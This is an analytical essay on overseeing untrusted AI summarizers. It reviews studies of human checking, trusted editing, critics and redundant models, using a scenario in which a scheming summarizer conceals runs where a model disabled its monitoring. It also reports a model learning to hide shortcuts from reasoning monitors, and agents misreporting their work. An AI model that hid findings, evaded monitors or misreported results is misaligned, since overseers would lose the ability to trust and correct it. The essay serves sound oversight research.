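In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to real oversight by having 36 programmers supervise a coding agent. Each completed six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told the programmers that these checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

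Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. In the other 43, they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Almost everyone did some checking, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
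| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the defect without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five attempts, participants misread an on-screen result that revealed the defect.

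A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect immediately followed a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, an overseer who catches a summarizer in an error may relax again after a single good summary.

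### Better displays and misplaced confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's trace, the record of steps and screenshots the agent leaves as it works. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

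The second study compared three ways of condensing the trace: a flowchart of the agent's process, a summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

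For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the matching part of the trace. New participants used both this interface and the old one:

| | Old display | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
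| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Seconds taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. Twelve people each judged four answers on each display, and the gain in accuracy was two extra correct judgements out of 48. The intervals are so wide that accuracy could have improved a lot or fallen. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is slightly stronger.

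The new interface based its ticks and highlights on the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met. This is a serious weakness with untrusted models, because a scheming agent could have filled the whole checklist with ticks. One participant also noted that they could check particular facts, but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

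*AgentGUI* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, such as which files it had produced and how it had spent its time, and a better display raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. Finding a fact in a trace is easier than deciding whether the agent's conclusion is right, which may explain why this display helped when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display made little difference. The baseline was also low partly because people using the old display scored only 50% on one type of question.

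Changing when people intervene may help more than changing what they see afterwards. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies based on planning were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't improve people's success at correcting visible problematic actions to the same degree. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they already do some of this preventive work by setting limits beforehand and planning jointly with the agent. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, they rely more on spot checks and rules of thumb than on full review when they check finished work.

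### Doctors and other experts

Expertise only partly protects people from misleading AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

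These were suggested ratings, which may be easier to follow blindly than a summary. Studies of AI-written patient summaries give less direct evidence, because they mostly count the errors that clinicians noticed. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians spotted 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in clinician-written ones. One AI summary attributed an increase in diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The reviewer checked the full record and found that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The false explanation was medically plausible, so a reader with only the summary would have little reason to question it.

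*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes another summary that changed "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The evaluation relied on reports from ten physicians, so it can't show how many errors or omissions they missed.

Doctors may also read too much into an AI's silence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withholds predictions likely to be wrong. This avoided much of the harm that inaccurate predictions caused, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Clinicians who had used AI in their practice did not show this effect. The others seem to have taken silence as reassurance, unlike the suspicious receiver in economic models of disclosure, who takes it as bad news. An overseer could likewise be wrongly reassured by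 a summary that mentions no sabotage.

### Warnings, training and links to sources

General warnings have a poor record, and labeling text as AI-written may even raise trust. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu et al., 2026) found that disclosing a model's involvement made news articles seem slightly more trustworthy. Readers also can't rely on spotting AI prose themselves. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula et al., 2026), 69 people with expertise in machine learning, most of them with doctorates, read research abstracts. They were highly confident but couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a model had written, and they gave the best ratings to human abstracts that a model had polished.

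Training people about AI errors doesn't make them immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* presents a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

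Specific warnings look more promising. In another randomized trial, 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating produced by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Readers can use a warning about a particular case to decide where to focus, but a person or system must first identify the suspicious case.

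Explanations from the AI itself have helped less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a trial in which clinicians given systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Links to sources let a reader check a statement, but only if the reader follows them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some participants skipped screenshots when several supported the same point, and some treated the presence of evidence as a reason to accept a wrong answer. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that marks suspect sentences in a medical summary and important sentences in the source that the summary may have missed. Clinicians using it removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences, but only three took part, all of them co-authors. Even so, highlighting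 omissions suits overseers better than ordinary links, which lead only to material the summarizer included.

Wang and colleagues raise a further doubt about warnings. Their participants already said they trusted reviews over AI, yet the summaries influenced them. More scepticism might not help people who don't realise this has happened, but showing them how their rating changed might.

### Shoppers as stand-ins for overseers

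An overseer deciding whether to release a powerful model would have more expertise, more time and more to lose than a shopper earning $2.50 for a ten-minute survey, all of which could help them notice a misleading summary. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginner programmers fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. One participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

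Expecting deception should also help, and the same study gives a hint of how much. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed. One concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but they targeted their checks better. Practice may account for some of the gain. Despite having good reason for suspicion, participants still missed almost half of the defects in the second round, and their confidence hardly changed.

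In other respects the overseer's position is worse. A shopper could read all four reviews in a minute or two and correct a false impression, but an overseer with 10,000 records can't. The radiologists had seen only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, while an overseer might have received accurate summaries for months. The errors planted in these experiments also weren't tailored to the person checking, but a scheming summarizer could tailor its omissions to the overseer. We can therefore learn little about trained overseers from the exact effect sizes, but experts erred in the same direction as shoppers, and nothing in these experiments suggests that a trained overseer would reliably notice a misleading summary.

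### Reading raw content before the summary

The easiest change an overseer can make is to read some of the raw content before the summary. In Wang and colleagues' model, reading the reviews first removed more than half of a negative summary's influence on attitudes and almost half of a positive one's. An untrusted model would write a positive summary to get a dangerous project approved, but the experiment offers much less evidence about positive summaries.

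Order may matter less when the AI is good and the reader has to think independently. In a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion before the clinician and 82% when it did so after, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy with conventional resources was 75%. In both orders, the AI then wrote a comparison of its assessment with the clinician's, which may have drawn attention to disagreements that a plain summary would have obscured. The trial suggests that reading the case before seeing the AI's opinion need not reduce accuracy much when the AI is reliable.

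The overseer with ten hours could read ten records in one of those hours. Before opening the summary, they could write down a provisional verdict, their confidence in it, and a few questions the summary should answer. After reading the summary, they could record their verdict again. If it has changed from "reject" to "approve", they can look for the sentence that changed their mind and read the records behind it. Wang and colleagues used the same before-and-after comparison to detect influence that participants didn't report.

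The ten records must be chosen independently of the navigator, or the untrusted model would still control the first impression. Even a random draw can mislead, because people seem to give raw content more weight than it deserves. The shoppers sided with four reviews over a summary of many, although the researchers had picked reviews that all agreed. Ten clean records could likewise lead an overseer to dismiss an accurate summary that reports a rare but serious fault.

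Ten random records would also have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 12 runs in which the model switched off its monitoring. But they would show the overseer what an ordinary record looks like, including that each test run lists its conditions. An overseer who has seen that is more likely to ask for the failure rate under each condition, which would reveal the batch of 40.

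## Can a weaker, trusted model check and rewrite the summary?

A trusted model can remove some of the false and exaggerated claims from an untrusted model's summary, but it is much less likely to detect what the summary leaves out. The best claim-checking results come from a frontier model, which an overseer would normally have to treat as untrusted. A smaller model tested as a checker accepted more than half of the claims that researchers had found unsupported.

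### How trusted editing works

Trusted editing means having a trusted model check and rewrite an untrusted model's output before anyone uses it. The idea comes from research on how to use possibly misaligned models safely. For a summary of the 10,000 research records, the editor would:

1. split the summary into separate claims
2. find the records that each claim depends on, including any that count against it
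3. correct claims that the records contradict, and delete claims that nothing supports
4. soften claims that go further than the records do
5. give the overseer the edited summary, with a list of every change and the reason for it.

Researchers have worked out most of these steps while trying to make AI-written text more accurate. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) sets out a method in which a model extracts the claims from a news summary and gathers evidence about each one. Several models then score how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If λ(i,k) is model k's score for claim i, and m models give a valid score, then:

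s(i) = (1/m) Σ λ(i,k)

H = the highest s(i) of any claim in the summary

If H is below a set threshold, the summary passes unchanged. Otherwise the method revises the summary and checks it again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Using the highest score rather than the average makes sense for an overseer, because one dangerous falsehood among 40 true claims would hardly change the average. When the method finds no evidence for a claim, it gives the claim a neutral score of 0.5. But every claim about an archive should rest on some record, so when the summary covers an archive, the editor would do better to delete such a claim or mark it as unsupported.

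An editor that is weaker than the summarizer should change as little as possible, because it may mistake a claim it doesn't understand for an error. *CLFEC* (2026), which covers error correction in Chinese professional writing, applies this rule in a prompt that tells the model to leave alone anything it can't confidently identify as an error and to give a reason for each correction. The prompt also lets the model use its own knowledge to correct errors. That would be a mistake with research records, because a surprising result may be true and models already tend to alter claims they judge to be false.

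*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) compared repairing parts of a summary with regenerating all of it. In a human audit of 20 examples, repair reduced the number of unsupported claims in the first draft and introduced fewer new ones than regeneration did. But where later events had overturned much of the evidence, regeneration was better at removing outdated claims. The same problem could easily arise in an archive, for instance if an experiment in the third month undermined most of what agents had concluded in the first. An editor that worked sentence by sentence might then leave too many outdated conclusions in the summary.

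Exaggeration often involves changing only a word or two. In an example from *InFi-Check* (2026), a study of fact-checking, the faulty version changes a prediction that the film industry "should still reach" $9 billion in 2023 into a statement that it did. A research summary would make the same mistake if it described a safeguard as effective when the record contains only a prediction that it would work.

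Correcting a claim is usually better than deleting it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a help message in seven places on a website, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. Deleting the claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent did. A good correction would keep the six places where the agent added the message and flag the one where it didn't.

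The list of changes can also help the overseer detect a slant in the original summary. If nine out of ten corrections make the new model look less safe, that is evidence of one, even if each correction is minor.

### How much a weak model can learn from a strong one

Trusted editing relies on a weaker model to check a stronger one, so the gap in ability between them matters. A toy study from 2026 measured such a gap using 48 invented languages, built from grammar rules that occur in real ones. Each language had 100 short phrases with English translations. A strong model worked out the grammar from these examples and summarized it. A weaker model, the student, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases. All the models had a glossary, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

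The summarizers were Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The main student was Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. The best summary for it came from Opus, with a limit of 150 tokens (roughly 100 words).

| What Gemma had besides the glossary | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| A summary that Gemma wrote itself | No better than with the glossary alone |
| All 100 examples | 40% |
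| Opus's summary | 43% |
| Opus's summary and all 100 examples | 50% |

The difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error, so Opus's summary helped Gemma about as much as all 100 examples did. Sonnet's best summary helped only about as much as 15 examples, and Haiku's helped less than 10 examples would. Sonnet itself translated 93% of the phrases when it had the examples, close to Opus's 99%, so a model can be good at a task and still explain it poorly.

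An overseer therefore can't solve the problem by having the trusted model write the summary. Gemma had all the evidence and still couldn't write a summary that helped. Opus's summary helped Gemma more than the complete rulebook the researchers used to create the language. The advantage came from how Opus phrased the rules, not from leaving out the rare ones. A weak editor that rewrites freely could lose that phrasing, which is another reason to keep its changes small.

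The researchers also tested whether students could judge translations. For each new phrase, they wrote a correct translation and an incorrect one that used the right words but broke one grammar rule. With Opus's summary, Gemma's judgements were up to 77% accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, a still weaker model, translated no better with a summary than with the glossary alone, but its accuracy at judging translations rose from 51% to 64% when it had Opus's summary. So a model too weak to do a task may still be able to check the results.

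This is encouraging, but the students were using the summary to check something else, while a trusted editor has to check the summary itself against the raw content. Gemma judged translations less accurately from the 100 examples than from the summary, which is the text an editor is supposed to doubt. The study didn't test whether Gemma could find a mistake in a summary by comparing it with the examples.

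Some of the mistakes should be easy to find that way. In one language, the verb comes last, but Sonnet's summary put it second. An editor with a glossary could refute that with almost any example sentence. Haiku's summary of the same language had a less obvious fault: it gave "dani" as the word that makes a sentence negative, but omitted "fa", which replaces "dani" after verbs ending in a vowel. An editor that looked up the sentences containing "dani" would find that they were all negative, and might approve the claim. It would have to read other sentences to discover "fa", and nothing in the summary would prompt it to do so.

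The study also suggests giving the editor a longer summary than the overseer gets, because the editor might benefit from detail that would hinder the overseer. When students had to translate, their accuracy fell once summaries passed a certain length, by 6.8 percentage points for Opus's summaries (95% interval 1.3 to 12.5). When Gemma had to judge translations, its accuracy rose with summary length and then levelled off at around 300 tokens.

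When the researchers corrupted some of the examples so that they conflicted on word order, Opus often declined to state an order, while Sonnet kept stating one even with half the examples corrupted. Sonnet's answer gives an editor a claim to correct. Opus's caution is more honest, but an overseer of safety research would also want to know that the evidence conflicts.

Research archives are much messier than invented grammars, and their errors are more likely to share a cause than the random ones in this study. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B are old and small by the standards of late 2026, so a developer could probably find a more capable model to trust. But summarizers have improved too, and the difficulty of trusted editing depends on the capability gap between the trusted model and the summarizer.

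### A strong checker and a weak one

Yang and colleagues, who found unfaithful claims in more than a third of everyday work reports, also built a tool called FaithDetector to detect them. It gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the log of the preceding work, and instructions based on the kinds of false claim the researchers had already found. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the log, and returns a verdict with evidence and a reason. As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same report and log but asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

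They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of the method's accusations that are right, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it catches. The two combine into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same formula gives a score for faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1 and the baseline scored 80.42%, a difference of about 13 points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.5).

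In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", where more items load as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error and the baseline didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command had succeeded and normally creates that file.

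These results don't show that a trusted model can check and rewrite the summary, because GPT-6 Astra was one of the most capable models available in 2026. An overseer who used it as the editor would be relying on a second untrusted model.

The closest evidence about a weaker checker comes from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether agents' logs supported their claims in a study of 5,851 sessions. They checked its verdicts on 99 claims by hand. Haiku had passed 37 of the 63 claims they judged unsupported and rejected 7 of the 36 they judged supported.

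Haiku and the researchers agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Some of that would happen by chance. Haiku approved two-thirds of the claims and the researchers approved 36%, so random verdicts at those rates would agree 45.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.185

This was so low that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from Haiku's verdicts. In one unsupported claim from their sample, an agent reported that all tests passed when it had searched the text of the test files but never run them. Another agent reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload.

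| | GPT-6 Astra with FaithDetector's instructions | GPT-6 Astra with one question | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful or unsupported claims caught | 421 of 484 (87%) | 289 of 484 (60%) | 26 of 63 (41%) |
| Sound claims wrongly rejected | 42 of 1,872 (2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4%) | 7 of 36 (19%) |

The counts for GPT-6 Astra follow from the percentages that Yang and colleagues published. The comparison with Haiku is rough because the two studies used different claims and standards. Haiku's task was probably harder, since it judged only claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also chose their 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, so the sample doesn't reflect how common each kind was.

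Instructions may matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims when given only a general question and 87% when given FaithDetector's procedure. We can't tell from the study which part of the procedure helped, but a similar checklist might improve a weaker model too. The obvious experiment is to run FaithDetector on a model that developers would trust, but neither study did this.

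Haiku also wrongly approved claims five times as often as it wrongly rejected them. This is the worse kind of error for an overseer, who would have received unsupported claims with a trusted model's approval.

### Why omissions cost so much more to fix

A trusted model editing the summary, like a human overseer, can check a claim by reading the records it is based on, but it can find an omission only by reading the rest of the records.

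Suppose the summary of the archive makes 40 claims and each depends on three records. To check the claims, the editor has to read 120 records, which is 1.2% of the archive. If the whole archive is 20 million tokens, those records are about 240,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window of many current models. A person would need 12 hours to read them. To look for omissions, the editor has to read all 10,000 records, 83 times as many. With a context window of a million tokens, that would take at least 20 batches.

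A model can read 20 million tokens, but the editor's harder task is deciding whether the overseer would want to know about each record, and many of its decisions will be wrong. If it wrongly flags 2% of ordinary records, the rate at which FaithDetector rejected sound claims, the overseer will receive about 200 false alarms. Reading those at six minutes each would take 20 hours, twice the time the overseer has. Haiku's rate of 19% would produce about 1,900 false alarms, which would take 190 hours to read. Judging importance is a different task from checking claims, so the real rates could be higher or lower.

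The editor may also miss the problem altogether. If it fails to see why a disabled monitoring tool matters, it will probably miss all 12 test runs in which the model switched off its monitoring. A 41% chance of flagging each run would make it almost certain to flag at least one only if the chances were independent, and they aren't. If the editor reads the records in separate parts, it may also see a few isolated incidents and never work out that they make up 30% of one batch of tests.

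The summary that hid those runs contained only true sentences, so an editor could approve the whole summary. To confirm that monitoring stayed on throughout 99.4% of the 2,000 runs, the editor would have to check every run, and it would find the 12 exceptions. But if it were told to make only minimal changes, it would leave the sentence as it was because the figure is correct. An overseer can avoid this by telling the editor to list the exceptions behind any percentage and report what they have in common.

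That helps only if the summary mentions monitoring, because otherwise none of its claims will lead the editor to the 12 runs. The overseer could still ask the editor to search for particular problems, or compare the summary with one that another model wrote separately.

Research on correction contains little evidence of how often editors restore omissions, partly because researchers seldom measure it. The audit in *Detect, Remask, Repair*, for example, counted missing information as an error only when the summary also made an unsupported claim.

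### Links from claims to evidence

A summarizer can make the editor's work easier by linking each claim to its evidence. The kind of link depends on what the claim is about. In the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, 62.7% of claims were about actions, 32.0% were about outcomes, and 5.3% were about things the agent hadn't done.

They suggest linking a claim about an action to the logged action, and a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. For example, "All tests pass" should link to a test run. If the log contains no test run, the overseer's display could mark the claim as unverified. Even a weak model may be able to notice a missing link, and sometimes ordinary software can too. In their study, simple rules settled 45.2% of claims, for instance by searching the log for the name of a file. Software can also check a claim such as "I did not modify the settings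 file" by searching the whole log for changes to that file.

A link to a passage doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim. *Where did you get that?* (2025), which studies links between summaries and their sources, lists ways a statement can conflict with the passage it cites. The statement may misstate the action, the people or things involved, or the time or place, or it may add information that the passage doesn't contain. An editor can check for these errors by reading one passage per link, which is about the easiest kind of check.

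Yang and colleagues recommend showing the evidence next to the claim. One agent reported "All clean" after running a tool that looks for errors in code. The agent had filtered the tool's output down to a line with the number of files checked and a note that no fixes had been applied. A reader shown that line could have told that the check had finished, but not that it had found no errors.

Yang and colleagues also want agents to state the conditions of each check and what remains unchecked. For the plugin that froze after passing a test with a simulated program, an accurate report would have given the test result and said that the agent had not yet tried it with the real program. They haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

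If the summarizer chooses the links, it also chooses what the editor reads first. The editor should therefore run its own search for each important claim and look for records that contradict it. This takes extra work, but far less than reading the whole archive.

### Training a summarizer on the editor's corrections

Once an editor has made thousands of corrections, developers may want to use them to train a better summarizer. But if the summarizer loses reward whenever the editor catches a false claim, it can raise its score by becoming more accurate or by saying less about subjects where it makes mistakes.

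In October 2026, Google disclosed an accident of this kind with a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on Argon. During a small training run, separate from any released model, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) to what the model wrote while reasoning.

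Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

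If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

According to Google's report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors so that the model's reasoning remains useful for finding misbehaviour. Developers can't follow exactly the same policy with summaries, because they have to train models to write good ones, but they can keep the trusted editor's verdicts out of training and use them only to evaluate summarizers.

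Yang and colleagues warn that if developers train on such verdicts, penalizing only false claims will encourage omission. They propose a test with three reports on the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same mark for the work, but the accurate report should get the highest mark for reporting. For a research archive, the reporting mark would have to reflect omissions as well as errors, so someone would need to know what was in the records before the summarizer described them.

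## What does a second, independent summarizer add?

A second summarizer makes the overseer less likely to miss an important record entirely. Different models tend to make mistakes in the same places, so the gain is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. A second model helps most when it searches the raw content itself and is rewarded for finding what the first one left out.

Redundant summarizers are two or more models that describe the same object separately. In the simplest design, two models summarize the archive of 10,000 records without seeing each other's work, and the overseer investigates where their summaries differ. A developer can also show the first summary to a critic, a model rewarded for finding what the summary omits. In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts before a judge who can't read the source. All three designs can bring in records that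 the first summary omits, but an editor that only rewrites that summary will rarely do so.

### How often both models miss the same thing

Suppose each summarizer misses an important record with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses, so that r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both models always miss the same records. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first part is the probability for independent models. The second part is the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by p(1 − p), the variance of a single hit-or-miss outcome.

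If the archive contains 50 important records and p is 0.2, one summarizer working alone misses ten of them on average. With two, the result depends on r:

| Correlation between misses | Chance that both miss a record | Records missing from both summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.39 | 10.2% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

The correlation also affects how much two clean summaries should reassure an overseer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the archive contains one serious problem, and neither model reports problems that don't exist. If one summarizer finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. If a second also finds nothing, it falls to 0.4% if the models are independent, but only to 1.3% if r is 0.5.

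To estimate how many important records both models missed, an overseer might try a method that ecologists use to count animals. If each model reports 40 important records and 32 appear in both lists, the second model found 80% of the first model's records. Assuming it also found 80% of all the important records, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 48 different records, so both models missed two.

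This works only if the misses are independent. If r is 0.5, the lists will on average share 36 records and contain 44 distinct records between them, and the same calculation gives a total of 44.4. The overseer would conclude that the search was practically complete when six important records were still missing.

### How far models' errors coincide

The available measurements of r come from tests with right and wrong answers, and a model that answers questions badly in one area won't necessarily omit material from that area when it writes a summary. These measurements are still the best guide to what "independent" means for two language models.

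*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. If omissions were correlated in the same way and each summarizer missed 20% of important records (p = 0.2), the least correlated pair would both miss 6.6% of those records and the most correlated pair 13.6%.

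Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. For k models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and two models to 1.4. With this correlation, adding more models could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since two-thirds of the items came from those on which people disagreed moderately or strongly.

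More accurate models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An overseer should usually still prefer more accurate models, because they are less likely to both miss a record. Two models that each miss 10% of records, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, will both miss 6.4% of records, compared with 12% for two models that each miss 20% with a correlation of 0.5.

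Models' errors can be even more closely correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Forecasting errors vary in degree, so this figure can't be used in the formula for misses, and GPT-4o is an old model.

A developer can look for two summarizers that tend to make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Models whose answers compress well together share patterns in how they write. On ten separate benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Agreement barely changed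 with how much the answers differed in meaning (0.141 and 0.139), so two summaries that seem to say different things may still come from models that tend to make the same mistakes.

How an overseer combines the reports also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The last figure overstates what the group knew, because with 15 models one will sometimes guess correctly. Still, an overseer looking for omissions doesn't need the summaries to agree. If only one mentions a monitoring tool that stopped early, the overseer can still open the records to check.

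Two short summaries of 10,000 records will differ in many harmless ways, so following up every difference takes time. Asking both models for the same things, such as the highest failure rate in any batch, would make the differences easier to interpret. Two untrusted models might also coordinate on what to leave out, and then their agreement would be no evidence that the summaries are complete.

### Two summaries of one selection

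A second summarizer can't make up for a bad navigator. If one navigator picks 100 records and passes them to both models, neither can report anything in the other 9,900. Suppose the navigator leaves out an important record with probability q. Then:

P(missing from both summaries) = q + (1 − q)(p² + r·p(1 − p))

With q at 0.3, p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, both summaries omit an important record 38.4% of the time, compared with 44% for a single summary. Two perfect summarizers would still miss 30%.

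If a navigator skipped the 12 runs in which the new model switched off its monitoring, both summarizers would report that monitoring stayed on, which would be true of the records they saw. The overseer would then be more confident than before, because the two summaries agreed.

The same thing can happen without an explicit navigator. If two models rely on the same search index, or on the same model-written notes about the records, both miss whatever it leaves out. To add much, the second summarizer needs access to the raw content and its own way of searching it.

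### Rewarding a model for finding omissions

A critic makes omissions much faster to check. If it reports that the summary leaves out the 12 runs in a particular batch, the overseer can check this by opening those 12 records, which takes a little over an hour. If the critic may name only its five most serious omissions, and each concerns one record, checking them takes half an hour.

The limit matters because a critic rewarded for every complaint would produce hundreds. Developers could reward the critic only for omissions that the overseer confirms and penalize it for false alarms. The critic should also search the archive before it sees the summary, since the summary might otherwise influence where it looks.

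Evidence from a different task suggests that critics help weak judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved coding and logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. The judge read the solver's defence of its answer, either alone or with a response from a critic who could agree or disagree. Adding the critic raised macro-F1, the average of the scores for correct and incorrect answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models under the main prompts. It made no significant difference in the other two.

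In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the objections without testing them. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so further rounds of argument added little. The judge could see the whole problem throughout, but an overseer of a large archive can't see all of it.

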